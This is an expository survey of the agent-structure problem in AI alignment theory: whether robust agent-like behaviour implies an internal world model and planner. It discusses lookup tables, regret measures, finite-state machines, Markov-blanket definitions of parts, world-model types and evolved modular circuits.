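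Altair recommends starting with simpler versions. He would probably want an infinite environment class in the end, but he is also interested in what can be shown with finite classes. His view is compatible with Wentworth's if Wentworth's minimum applies to solutions and Altair's advice applies to steps towards them. Wentworth was explaining how he would judge entries for a prize, and Kwa originally offered proportional rewards for partial contributions. A theorem about a small class can be a step even if it isn't a solution, especially if its proof doesn't depend on the class being small.

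Altair and Wentworth still differ over refutations. Altair would be as excited by a proof that some policy performs robustly well without any agent structure as by a proof of the claim. Wentworth thinks a proof may use any one framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to cover all such frameworks and still hold when the environment has realistic structure, such as a finite speed at which information travels. He compares this with learning, which one can "prove" impossible by making the class of things to be learned general enough.

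In the hidden-bit game, the version of the claim that requires a planner is false. On Altair's view, this settles one simple version of the claim, but on Wentworth's view it hardly affects the general claim. Wentworth is probably right in this case, because the winning machine stores just one response for each value of a single hidden bit, and the number of stored responses would grow quickly in a richer world. A refutation that didn't use this shortcut would deserve more weight. A larger environment class would not satisfy Wentworth by itself, since he gives no credit for a theorem that establishes only equivalent behaviour.

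### What counts as steering

A target also needs a test of agent-like behaviour. Commenters on Wentworth's post proposed several conditions for such a test in response to counterexamples raised there. A condition makes the target more precise if an observer can check it without knowing what is inside the system. A condition that refers to models or planning, even indirectly, assumes the agent-like structure that the claim is supposed to establish.

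Flint's first example was a nuclear bomb, which very reliably changes everything around it. He doubted that it counted, because the result is disorder, and Eigil Rischel confirmed that a disordered outcome is by definition a large part of the state space. The original premise therefore excludes the bomb, but this exclusion depends on how one describes the states. If the description includes only whether a city is standing, the bomb steers the city into one of two states. A target has to specify the description before anyone applies the test.

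Adam Jermyn suggested also requiring the actions that achieve the outcome to be specific to the starting situation. A bomb or a black hole fails this condition because it does the same thing wherever it is. An observer can check the condition by varying the starting situation and watching what the system does, without assuming in advance that the system is agent-like. The condition is weak, though, because thermostats and wall-followers also respond to their circumstances.

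Dovetail's page *Agent* argues that a responsive system must have some kind of model. The argument is that the same sequence of actions can improve matters in one environment and make them worse in another, so a system that reliably improves matters must use its observations to determine which environment it is in. The wall-follower is a counterexample to the last step. No single sequence of turns solves every maze, and the wall-follower does use its observations, but it never determines which maze it is in. The argument works only for environments where a policy can't succeed just by reacting to what is in front of it.

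Requiring robustness excludes the pathogen and the automated exploit, but it may also assume the conclusion, depending on which disturbances one chooses. If the list contains exactly the disturbances that only a planner can overcome, the theorem is trivially true. If it contains every possible disturbance, no system passes. The hostile civilisation in Ruthenis's thermostat example comes close to the second case. A useful list would describe the disturbances in terms of the environment alone, for example "the software changes once a week, in one of these thousand ways".

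Ruthenis also gave a reason to expect a world model. To control something far away, a system has to predict and counteract whatever else affects that thing, and any internal process that makes this possible would be a world model "by definition". This definition makes half of the conclusion true automatically, and even a thermostat's switch might satisfy it. His other condition is that the system and its target must be exposed to the rest of the world. If both were behind an event horizon, simple rules could deal with the few influences that remained. This condition is better because it restricts the environment without assuming anything about the system.

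Rischel answered the exploit differently. He argued that hardly any of a computer's possible initial states contain a working exploit and a script to run it, so the case becomes likely only if we include the programmer, who has a world model. Flint objected that hardly any arrangements of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen atoms contain a programmer either, and that an exploit is much simpler than a human being. The objection succeeds, because if we exclude the script for being improbable, we must also exclude agents, which are even less probable. And if we can always add the builder to the system, no artefact could ever be a counterexample.

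The spreading species survives most of these conditions. Natural selection responds to circumstances, copes with many disturbances and has no builder. Flint compared it to a computer that sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and makes more like them. It is hard to locate a model or a plan in this process. He then described a faster version, in which the computer uses video from the robots to train a predictor of how each design will perform, and searches for designs with good predictions. The predictor is clearly a world model and the search is clearly a planner, but he added them only to save time. A time limit might therefore exclude systems without a model and a planner, which robustness can't do, and it concerns only behaviour. The limit would still need an independent justification, since one could always set it just below the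 time needed by the fastest known system without a planner. Flint suspected that an explicit model with a search over it is only one of several ways to organise information for action.

### Scores

An ordering over states assumes the least of any score, because it specifies only which outcomes are better than others. Altair's definition of optimisation needs nothing more, but he is unsure when such an ordering is enough to rank whole collections of trajectories. Suppose two environments are equally likely and outcomes can be bad, middling or good. Policy A gets the middling outcome in both environments, while policy B gets the good one in the first and the bad one in the second. The ordering can't rank A against B. Expected utility can if the bad outcome is given the value 0, the middling one x and the good one 1. A then scores x and B scores ½, so A is better if x is above ½. Without such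 values, one can discard a policy only if another does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A target based on an ordering may therefore leave a great many policies in place.

A system that steers towards a narrow set of outcomes can be scored by entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the outcomes are. A comment under *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* explains how to turn expected utility into an entropy score. If the utility U has an upper limit, subtracting a constant makes it always negative, and one can then define a variable Z whose entropy, given U, is −U bits. The average entropy of Z given U is −E[U], so reducing it is the same as raising expected utility. Defining Z still requires someone to choose the utilities.

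Regret can be bounded in the worst case or on average. Richens and colleagues require that for every goal up to a certain length, the policy's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Nayebi requires only that the average shortfall over a set of test tasks is small. Consider a policy that does perfectly on 95 of 100 tasks and fails completely on the other five. Its average regret is 0.05, but its worst-case regret is 1, so a worst-case theorem doesn't apply to it. An average-case theorem does, but its conclusion also holds only on average, so the recovered model can be badly wrong about whatever the five failed tasks were testing. For real systems, average regret is more practical because testers can estimate it from a random sample of tasks, whereas no sample can rule out complete failure on a task outside it.

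Both kinds of regret stay low when choosing the worse action makes little difference. In Nayebi's formula, a policy that always takes an action with a 49 per cent chance of success instead of one with 51 per cent has a regret of 0.02/0.51, or about 0.04. If the chances are 10 and 90 per cent, the regret is about 0.89. Low regret is therefore good evidence that a policy distinguishes the second pair of actions, but almost no evidence that it distinguishes the first.

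In the hidden-bit game, the choice between average and worst-case scoring changes which machines look good. Over ten rounds, the four winning machines get 10 guesses right in one world and 9 in the other. Their worst-case score, the result in the worse of the two worlds, is therefore 9, and no other machine scores more than 5. Allowing any shortfall of less than 4 from the best score then leaves only the winners, whereas with the average score the shortfall has to be below 2. But the worst-case score gives 5 both to the machines that average 7.5 or 7, which make some use of the verdicts, and to a machine that alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the verdicts are. The average score ranks the alternating machine below the others, at 5. The worst-case score is better for a target about which machines hold the bit, and the average score is better for one about whether a machine responds to evidence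 at all.

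## Choosing a class of programs and excluding lookup tables

A lookup table can match any policy that runs for a limited number of decisions, so no test of behaviour over that period can distinguish the two. The table lists every possible sequence of observations and the action the policy takes after each. If the policy is deterministic, the rows don't need to list earlier actions, because the earlier rows already determine them. If it acts partly at random, each row gives probabilities instead of a single action, and must list the earlier actions as well as the observations.

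The cost is size. With k possible observations per step and t decisions, the table for a deterministic policy has

1 + k + k² + … + k^(t−1)

rows: one for the first decision, which no observation precedes, k for the second, and so on. One-bit observations and ten decisions give 1,023 rows, and thirty decisions give 1,073,741,823. With a thousand possible observations, ten decisions already need about 10^27 rows.

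The largest such tables come from the philosophy of mind. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a table could carry on an hour's typed conversation and still have "the intelligence of a toaster". *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) estimates the table's size. Even if the human judge has to build each message mostly from the 10,000 most common words, there are about 3 × 10^367 possible messages per turn, while the observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths. Over fifty exchanges, the exponent grows to about 18,000. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a conversation a store of a given size can support. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, could support about 37 seconds, or 27 if signals have to cross it in time. A store one mile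 in radius with a terabit per cubic centimetre could support less than six seconds.

These sizes apply when every sequence of observations can occur, but often only a few can. If the environment class contains m deterministic environments, a deterministic policy produces one history in each, so a table for that policy needs at most 1 + m(t − 1) rows. For the two worlds of the hidden-bit game, the limit is 19 rows for ten rounds and 59 for thirty. A target that relies on tables being large therefore needs enough environments, or enough randomness in them, to produce very many histories.

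### A bound on description length

Altair's cap on the length of a policy's description excludes tables once they outgrow it. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), a post from a fellowship that he ran, calculates when this happens. Suppose that a black box has given the correct output for n different inputs. A table that stores all of them has 2n entries. It can abbreviate them with a code, but a program can tell the codewords apart only if their lengths l_i satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1. The shortest code under this constraint gives log₂(2n/k_i) bits to an entry that occurs k_i times. The table therefore takes up at least

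L = Σ k_i log₂(2n/k_i)

bits, where the sum runs over the distinct entries. If no entry occurs twice, L is 2n log₂(2n).

The post's example is a box that adds a thousand zeros to the end of any string. Suppose its program is 1,000 bits long. After 71 correct answers, with all inputs and outputs different, a table would need at least 1,015 bits, so the box can't be using one. It may still compute some other function that agrees with the expected one on those 71 inputs. The post calls its result a very weak selection theorem, which is fair, since it infers only one fact about the program's structure from its length and some of its behaviour, that it is not a table.

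Even this depends on what counts as a table. The post requires a table to store each input. But if the rows are in a fixed order, the program can find a row by its position and store only the actions. The ten-round table then takes 1,023 bits, while the formula gives about 13,000. A 2,000-bit program could contain the whole ordered list and still pass the test.

Programs that combine computation with a lookup table also pass. The discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives the example of a program that squares the last digit of a number by finding the digit and looking up its square in a list of ten. The post's author counts this as computing the function, because a program of fixed length gives the right answer for every input. The author accepts that excluding tables anywhere in a program would have to be based on the number of distinct outputs. That would not help with a policy that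 has only two actions.

A cap on description length excludes behaviours as well as tables. There are 2^1023 ways to fill in the actions of the ten-round table, but fewer than 2^1001 descriptions of at most 1,000 bits. A cap of 1,000 bits therefore excludes all but about one in four million behaviours, however they are implemented. This does no harm if the good policies are compressible, which depends on the environments.

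Two kinds of program fit under any reasonable cap. One is a short rule that works, such as wall-following in loop-free mazes. The other is a short program that runs a planner on every possible history, stores the results in a table, and then only reads the table. Its description contains a planner, but an observer who examined the running system after the table was built would find only the table in use.

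### Robustness to a larger environment class

Altair also suggests testing policies in more environments. Eventually, some histories will have no row in a finite table, but an agent may still handle them. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* makes this precise for an environment that grows in layers. Each layer adds states and goals, and a policy's performance is its chance of success summed over all combinations of starting state and goal. Because a policy must do something on every input, Cross gives each table a default action for inputs it doesn't list.

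Such tables are provably not robust. A finite table has entries for only finitely many combinations of starting state and goal, say c of them. The starting state and goal stay in the input throughout a run, so in a run with any other combination, no entry applies and the policy takes its default action at each step. Its total success is therefore at most c more than that of the policy that always takes the default action. If a policy's success grows faster than that of every constant policy, the policy can't be a table.

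Cross then turns to finite automata. If a policy is not a table with a default, at least two actions each follow infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can process infinitely many inputs only by going through loops, so there is a loop for each of the two actions. These can be the same loop, as in a machine that alternates between two states with different actions, so the theorem establishes only that at least two states lie on loops.

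The premise is stronger than necessary. Cross compares orders of growth, so it doesn't count a policy that succeeds at every goal as more robust than a constant policy that succeeds at half of them. But the inequality excludes tables as long as the policy's lead over every constant policy grows without limit, and succeeding at every goal instead of half gives such a lead.

The robustness criterion does not exclude crude rules, as long as they cover infinitely many cases. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* asks about a table that divides the input by the number of rows and uses the remainder to pick a row, so that every input has one. By Cross's definition this is not a lookup table, provided that at least two of its actions recur forever. The criterion also requires an environment class that grows without end, but a real system faces a finite number of tests, and a large enough table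 can pass all of them.

### Limits on memory and time

A memory limit excludes large lookup tables directly. With one-bit observations and actions, a trillion bits can store an ordered lookup table for 39 decisions, and doubling the memory makes room for one more decision.

The policy may, however, be able to use its environment as memory. In the comments on *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post from the Dovetail fellowship, the author accepts that an environment which records the policy's actions and later shows them to it works like a writable tape, so the two together can do things that a finite machine can't do alone. The author avoids this by assuming that observations don't depend on past actions, or that the environment keeps no record of them. Either assumption suits a study of what finite memory can do, but a policy that steers its environment changes the environment's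 state and usually observes some of the change. A target about steering would be better if it also limited the number of environment states and counted them as possible memory.

A tight limit on the time per decision would exclude a planner before it excluded a lookup table. McDermott describes the conversation table as a tree in which each message from the judge leads down one branch, so finding the reply takes very few steps, while a planner has to compare alternatives. A limit on total time, including the time to prepare the program, does exclude large tables, because writing out a billion rows takes at least a billion steps.

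Time limits may be more useful against another kind of counterexample. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a program that improves a plan step by step. At each step it draws several possible world models at random, checks how well each fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan a little for each one, giving more weight to those that fit better. The program should arrive at the same plan as one that first builds a model and then plans with it, but it never stores its overall picture of the world and generally needs more computation. Flint would therefore find it very interesting if somebody showed that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning, though he doesn't prove this himself.

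### The table's causal history

Garrabrant allows lookup tables. In the longer version of his conjecture, a program that behaves like an agent must have agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention. The third possibility covers the case of a program that prints every possible table. One of those tables behaves like an agent, and the agent-like architecture would be in the process that picks it out.

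Block took a similar view of his conversation table and attributed all its intelligence to the programmers. McDermott replies that nobody would have to imagine the conversations, because if a computer model of a mind existed, automatic program transformations could turn it into a table. This is compatible with Garrabrant's clause, since the table's history would contain the model. McDermott also argues that the table would have whatever mental states one is willing to attribute to the model. If the same were true of agent-like structure, every table compiled from an agent would have that structure too, and the agent-structure problem would lose the distinction between behaviour and mechanism it depends on.

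In small settings, a table can get the best possible score by chance, which is a problem for the clause. In ten rounds of the hidden-bit game, a table needs the right guess in 18 particular rows to get that score, so one randomly filled table in 262,144 succeeds. Someone could keep filling in tables at random and testing them until one gets the top score. This process contains no model of the game and no plan for playing it, unless trial and error counts as both. Garrabrant does want his notion of agent-like architecture to include evolution. But on that reading, the training of neural networks presumably counts too, and every trained network satisfies the clause whatever it contains. The clause protects the conjecture from tables, but it leaves the conjecture implying almost nothing about the system under examination. Adding the programmer to the automated exploit causes the same problem.

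### Finite-state machines

A target also needs a policy class in which "structure" has a definite meaning. Few worked results exist for any candidate class. Six people worked a few hours a week on an AI Safety Camp project in early 2024, with Altair as research lead, but the project was too short to find and prove a theorem. The length bound, Cross's theorem and the characterisation of finite-state machines in *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* all came later.

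The machines in this last post read one observation at a time. At each step, the current state and the observation together determine the action and the next state. A deterministic behaviour is within the reach of some such machine exactly when it meets three conditions:

- it produces one action per observation;
- later observations never change earlier actions;
- the possible histories fall into finitely many classes, where two histories belong to the same class if the same future observations would always lead to the same future actions.

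This is the counterpart, for machines with outputs, of the Myhill–Nerode theorem about machines that only accept or reject strings.

One of the post's examples reads a binary number from its leading bit and outputs, after each bit, the remainder on division by 3. For the input 101 the outputs are 1, 2 and 2, the remainders of 1, 2 and 5. A new bit b turns a remainder r into the remainder of 2r + b, so two histories have the same future exactly when their remainders are equal. This gives three classes, so three states are enough. The post gives k classes for division by any k, but this fails for even numbers. For example, the remainder on division by 2 is the latest bit, which a machine with one state can repeat. By contrast, no finite machine can output 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is a perfect square, because the histories then fall into infinitely many classes.

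The classes also determine the smallest machine. Two histories that lead to the same state have the same future, so every machine with the behaviour needs at least one state per class. If a machine has exactly one state per class, the behaviour determines where every arrow leads and which action goes with it. Two smallest machines can therefore differ only in the names of their states.

This is a case where behaviour determines structure. If the machine must be finite and as small as possible, the actions it takes in response to its observations determine every state and transition inside it. The size requirement also deals with lookup tables. A table is a tree-shaped machine with a separate state for every history, and merging its equivalent states turns it into the smallest machine.

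The theorem applies only if the machine's behaviour is specified for every sequence of observations, including those that never occur. In the hidden-bit game, for example, two winning machines with the same first guess differ only in an arrow that no game uses. Both are as small as possible, and no number of games would show which of them is playing. Training also doesn't generally produce the smallest machine, and a larger one can contain almost any extra structure.

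Even when the complete behaviour is known and the machine is the smallest that produces it, the theorem does not establish whether a device has separate modelling and planning parts, because the machine's states are only labels. For example, tracking the remainder on division by 15 takes 15 states. One device could keep the remainder on a single dial with 15 positions. Another could keep the remainders on division by 3 and by 5 in two registers, update each separately, and combine them to produce the output. Both are the same machine in the theorem's sense, although the second has two parts. The machine also doesn't show whether a device plans, because comparing a million plans and reading one stored action are both represented as a single step from observation to action.

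### Circuits and programs

Circuits show what happens within a decision because every intermediate value has its own wire. A feedforward neural network is similar, with weighted sums in place of logic gates. Both classes contain lookup tables. A network, for example, can use one unit for each row. Both classes therefore need a size limit to exclude them.

In these classes, behaviour no longer determines a unique smallest member. For example, two different circuits can compute whether exactly one of two input bits is 1. One checks that at least one bit is 1 and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either holds. Both use three gates, which is the minimum when only and-gates and or-gates are counted and negation is allowed anywhere, but they compute different intermediate facts. A proof that good performance requires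 a particular internal organisation will therefore need to assume more than minimal size.

Another reason Wentworth looks beyond lists of states is that a solution should in principle be able to describe neural networks and living organisms without an exponential blow-up. Every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so a theory of state machines would have to work without treating each state separately.

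| Policy class | What excludes large tables | Does complete behaviour fix the smallest member? | What is visible within one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machines | A limit on states | Yes, up to the names of states | Nothing |
| Circuits and small neural networks | A limit on gates or units | No | Wiring and intermediate values |
| Programs up to a fixed length | The limit on length | Not in general | Every step |
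| All programs | Nothing | Not in general | Every step |

Programs up to a fixed length are closest to Altair's template. The class is finite, and its programs can have parts that call one another, as a model and a planner normally would. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and a short program may run for a very long time or never stop unless its running time is also limited.

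### The objection from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem gives a general objection to the claim for the class of all programs, even though the theorem concerns what a program computes and not how. If agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure went together in all programs, and one could always recognise the structure by reading the code, then reading the code would also settle whether a program behaves like an agent, which Rice's theorem rules out.

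This argument is valid, but it requires the implication to hold in both directions. Garrabrant did ask for a class of architectures that can be specified equally well by function or by syntax, and he saw that this might conflict with the spirit of Rice's theorem. He hoped a probabilistic version that included the program's whole causal history might avoid the conflict. The claim in Kwa's statement of the agent-structure problem is only that behaviour makes structure very probable. That claim allows structure without the behaviour and doesn't require a procedure that recognises the structure in every program.

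Wentworth expected somebody to offer Rice's theorem as a disproof. He argued in advance that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs, and that the theorem applies only if the claim is stated in a rather particular way. He therefore doesn't regard the objection as evidence against the claim in practice. His model for a convincing disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, whose proof concerns one system of arithmetic but carries over to any other that is expressive enough.

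Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the narrower classes. One can decide whether two finite-state machines behave alike by reducing both to their smallest form and comparing the results. If programs have a time limit and a finite number of possible inputs, one can run them on every input. This may take far too long in practice, but it is possible in principle. Wentworth's reply therefore answers this objection, although it doesn't support the claim itself. Anyone who relies on the reply still has to say which programs real agents resemble.

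Finite-state machines are the natural choice for a target about memory, because the Myhill–Nerode theorem already determines which histories a policy must distinguish. A target about planning has to use circuits or programs, because they show the computation between observation and action, though no comparable theorem relates that computation to behaviour.

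## Defining agent-like structure so that it can be checked

Every step of a circuit or program can be inspected, but the inspector must know which arrangements of steps count as a planner or a world model. *Defining agents*, a page on the same site as Dovetail's account of the problem, describes the aim as a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and, if so, where. Since agents have world models and values, finding an agent would probably involve finding where the system represents them. Researchers who knew these locations could also try to give the system's search a different goal.

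### Parts defined by their interfaces

Wentworth defines the two parts of an agent, a search process and a world model, by their inputs and outputs. The search process takes a goal and returns a plan. It doesn't have to use what he calls brute-force search, which lists the possible actions and evaluates each one. The world model takes in observations, probably updates its internal state, and answers queries from the search process.

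The definition is structural because each part may interact with the rest of the system only through its interface. Wentworth expresses this with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the statistical dependence between a part and everything outside it. Let X stand for the inside of the part, Y for the outside and B for the blanket. For anyone who knows B, learning Y gives no further information about X:

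P(X, Y | B) = P(X | B) P(Y | B).

For the search process, B consists of the goal that goes in and the plan that comes out. An equivalent test measures how many bits of information X and Y still share when B is known. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero exactly when the equation holds.

Wentworth requires the information shared between inside and outside, once the goal and the plan are known, to be only approximately zero. A cosmic ray may flip a bit in somebody's brain, but this noise carries no information from outside. Suppose that an inner bit and an outer bit are each 0 half the time, even when the goal and the plan are known. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, they share 0.53 bits, which is a serious leak. At 51 per cent agreement, they share about 0.0003 bits.

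Taken literally, this blanket is too small. The search process is supposed to query the world model, so queries and answers cross its boundary as well as goals and plans. B must therefore include them, unless the problem given to the search process already contains the relevant part of the model. If the search process has a memory, B must also include earlier messages. Otherwise, a search process that remembers yesterday's goal would share information with whatever set that goal, and would wrongly fail the test.

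Wentworth calls the form of queries to the world model "a wide-open question". A query could ask for the probability of an event, the next state after a given action, or one complete way the world might be. He expects goals to contain pointers into the model, since a goal has to refer to something in the world. A commenter, Tor Økland Barstad, doubts that the search has to take place in a world model. Computer scientists routinely convert one problem into another, and a powerful optimiser might convert its problem into a more abstract one and search there, in which case an inspector looking for queries about the world would find queries about the abstract problem instead.

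The definition is also more permissive than it looks, because it counts some lookup tables as search processes. A table that lists a plan for each of a thousand goals takes in a goal and returns a plan, and it can be perfectly isolated from the rest of the system. Wentworth gives no credit for theorems that show only behavioural equivalence, but his definition identifies each part by its own behaviour. The only structure it requires is the division into parts and the connections between them. Anyone who wants a stricter definition has to limit the size of the parts, for the same reasons that apply to whole policies, or define what happens inside them.

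### A planner that never stores its model

Alex Flint's program for improving a plan with randomly drawn world models tests whether an agent has to be divided in this way. Let p be a plan, w a possible world model, J(p, w) the score of the plan if w is true, and L(w) a measure of how well w fits the observations. Let q(w) be the probability of drawing w. A planner with separate parts would first calculate a weight for every model,

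P(w) = q(w) L(w) / Z,

where Z makes the weights add up to 1. It would then look for the plan with the highest average score, Σ P(w) J(p, w).

Flint's program starts with any plan and, in each round, draws N models and updates the plan:

p ← p + η Σ L(wᵢ) ∇J(p, wᵢ).

Here η is a small step size, and ∇J is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The average step over all possible draws is ηNZ times the gradient of Σ P(w) J(p, w), so the program moves, on average, in the same direction as a planner with access to all the weights.

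Suppose a dial should point to a hidden number, which is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the penalty is half the squared error. The observations have probability 0.8 if the number is 0 and 0.2 if it is 10. The best setting is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. Flint's program draws one model at a time and might start with the dial at 5. Drawing "0" then moves the dial by −4η and drawing "10" moves it by +1η, so the dial drifts downwards. At 2, the moves are −1.6η and +1.6η, so the drift stops. If the step size η shrinks at a suitable rate, the dial settles there. The program never stores the pair of weights or a best guess about the number.

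Flint concludes that the best agents can't all be neatly separated, because every separated agent has an equally good counterpart that isn't. This is a little too strong, because his first version assumed that the agent both models and plans by gradient descent, and the counterpart reaches the same plan only in the limit of unlimited time. Gradient steps can also get stuck at a plan that no small change improves. But one equally good counterpart refutes the claim that only separated systems can be optimal, so a theorem with that conclusion has to limit computing time or exclude such counterparts in some other way.

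The construction refutes neither Kwa's statement, which allows improbable exceptions, nor the idea that the most efficient agents are separated. Suppose that the world consists of 20 switches, all settings are equally likely to be drawn, and the observations fit only one of them. Flint's program then needs an average of about a million draws for each step that moves the plan. Keeping the model that fits would speed it up, and a program that does so has begun to store a world model. It can also reuse that model when the goal changes. However, a program can sometimes save even more time by storing responses instead of models, as the winning machines in the hidden-bit game do. Efficiency would favour separation only if the goals or situations varied too much for stored responses.

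The commenter Q Home questioned whether the model had really disappeared, since finding the models that fit best would seem to require modelling that is independent of planning, and perhaps a stored pointer to the best ones. The program needs no pointer, because it draws new models every time and discards the old ones. But the routine that scores models does run separately from the routine that changes the plan. Whether Flint's program is a counterexample depends on the world model's interface, which Wentworth left open. If a query may take the form "give me a possible world and its weight", the program's routines can answer it, and the program has a world model. If the model has to be a stored data structure, the program has none.

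Q Home also pointed out that the program stores its current best plan separately from the models. But a plan is not a world model, even if someone can infer facts about the world from it. In the dial example, an observer who knows the penalty can divide the final setting by ten to recover the weight, 0.2. This is a small case of model recovery, and it works even though no separate component holds the weight. Flint suspects he could entangle modelling and planning further, until nobody could objectively identify a model, but he gives no construction.

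### What a world model is a model of

Suppose that an inspector does find a stored data structure. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, point out that it could be a model of at least three things:

- the environment, in which case it predicts future observations for any future actions;
- the agent, in which case it predicts future actions for any future observations;
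- the two coupled together, in which case it predicts the actions and observations that actually occur.

The paper defines a smallest possible model for each of these. Two histories belong to the same state if they lead to the same predictions, and the current state, latest action and latest observation determine the next state. This is similar to how the smallest finite-state machine merges histories, except that the predictions here are probabilities.

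Their main example has a hidden bit. Action 0 resets it to the result of a fair coin toss, and action 1 holds it. After each action, the observation shows the bit but is wrong with probability η, which lies between 0 and ½. Take η = 0.1. After a reset and an observation of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.9. If the agent holds and sees another 1, the probability rises to 0.988, and a third 1 raises it to 0.9986. Each further 1 multiplies the odds by nine, and each 0 divides them by nine. Each new probability gives a different prediction for the next observation, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

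Now let a simple controller choose the actions. It resets the bit and then holds it once. If the observation after the hold is 1, it holds once more before the next reset, and if it is 0, it resets immediately. The controller has three memory states and never holds more than twice in a row, so the long runs of holds that make the full model infinite never occur. The coupled system needs only five states:

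- the controller is about to reset;
- it is about to hold for the first time, and the bit is 1 with probability 0.9;
- it is about to hold for the first time, and the bit is 1 with probability 0.1;
- it is about to hold for the second time, and the bit is 1 with probability 0.988;
- it is about to hold for the second time, and the bit is 1 with probability 0.5.

Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model. It predicts observations only for actions the controller might take after the given history, and returns a failure symbol for any other action.

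| Model | States in the example |
|---|---|
| Environment, for all possible actions | Infinitely many |
| Agent, for all possible observations | 3 |
| Environment and agent coupled | 5 |
| Environment, for the controller's own actions only | 6, including a failure state |

Baltieri and colleagues prove that the model of the coupled system always determines the restricted environment model, which has at most one more state than the coupled model. No such relation holds in general for the full environment model. A compact model that predicts everything a system does and observes is therefore not evidence that the full environment model is compact.

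A partial target changes considerably depending on which model its conclusion requires a policy to contain. If it requires the full environment model, no finite-state machine can satisfy the conclusion in this example, however well it performs. The target could instead allow approximate models, such as one that counts how many more 1s than 0s have appeared since the last reset but caps the count at 2 and −2. After ten 1s and then eight 0s, the true count would be 2 but the capped count would be −2, so a policy using the capped count would be almost certain of the wrong value. With η = 0.1, however, eight 0s follow a run of ten 1s in a hold only about once in a hundred million times. Whether the capped model is good enough therefore depends on whether the target weights histories by their probability.

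The restricted model has the opposite weakness, because it can be too easy to contain. A policy that always resets observes only fair coin tosses, so its restricted model has one ordinary state and the failure state, and the policy needs no memory to "contain" the ordinary one. More importantly, a planner has to compare the action it takes with actions it rejects. A deterministic policy's restricted model can't support that comparison, because it covers only one action after each history. A target that requires a planner should therefore also require a world model that covers at least the alternatives under consideration. A reasonable compromise is to require predictions for every action that is useful for some goal in the test set, even if the policy would not take that action for its current goal.

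The controller doesn't necessarily contain any of these models. Its three memory states don't distinguish between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the first hold, although the restricted model does. Baltieri and colleagues offer their models as reference points for researchers who find a representation in a trained network and want to know what it represents. A selection theorem would still have to prove that the network must contain such a representation.

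### Evolved circuits as a test of structure

Research on modularity in biology provides a test case with a structural outcome. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks to find out when they would develop separate parts. *Facilitated Variation*, a later study with the same kind of circuits, describes the method. The circuits consist of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1, and a string of bits specifies the wiring. A circuit's fitness is the fraction of all possible inputs for which it gives the desired output. The simulation starts with random circuits, mutates them and selects the fittest.

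Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits towards a goal that divided obviously into parts, such as "x and y differ, or z and w differ". While this goal stayed the same, the circuits had no corresponding division. When Kashtan and Alon changed the goal every 20 generations but kept its components, for example by replacing "or" with "and", the circuits developed modules that matched the components and reached a given level of performance much faster. Random changes of goal did not have this effect on structure, according to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review of such work.

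The measure of modularity uses only the wiring. Network scientists divide the nodes into groups and compare the number of links inside the groups with the number expected by chance:

Q = Σ [ l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)² ].

L is the total number of links, l_s is the number inside group s, and d_s is the sum of the number of links at each node in the group. Q is 0.41 for two groups with five internal links each and one link between them, and 0.05 for two groups with three internal links each and five between them. Kashtan and Alon used a normalised version, which makes networks of different sizes comparable.

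Their result matters for the agent-structure problem because circuits can have the same behaviour with or without the modules. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, a later study from the same group, evolved four populations of 1,000 circuits each towards the goal "x equals y, and w equals z", with a tenth of each population migrating to neighbouring ones every generation. After a few thousand generations, the best circuits made no errors and had 11 gates, the fewest that can achieve the goal, but they were not modular. A straightforward modular design needs 12 gates, with five for each "equals" and two for the "and". A target that relies on short descriptions to produce separate parts therefore can't assume that the shortest solution has separate parts.

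*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains why simulated evolution usually behaves this way. Non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even if the simulation starts with a modular solution, the modules can be connected in so many ways that some connection almost always increases fitness. In the model, modularity arises when the components of the goal vary, and the 2012 review reports that it declines again when the variation stops.

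Attempts to obtain the result in other experiments have had mixed success. A team that Wentworth mentored tried to reproduce the neural-network version but didn't get the result the 2005 paper describes. The team had not tested the logic circuits. In the discussion of its plans, a reader described a small experiment with a network that had to add two handwritten digits. Changing one digit altered the network's internal activity by 0.68 on a relative scale after ordinary training, and by about 0.55 if the weights of the two digits in the sum had varied during training. This is a modest shift towards separate processing, but it comes from about four runs and the reader was dissatisfied with the measure. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports no increase in modularity for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes had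 a changing target. Because that study used a different model, its result limits how general the effect is but doesn't refute the original experiment.

Penalizing connections has produced modules more reliably. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson compared networks selected for performance alone with networks selected for both performance and few connections, while the goal stayed the same. One task had five separate parts, each of which required the network to tell whether two inputs differed. Evolution produced a separate module for each part in nearly every trial with the penalty, and almost never without it. The networks evolved with the penalty also performed better. Another group found the same main result for computer chip designs.

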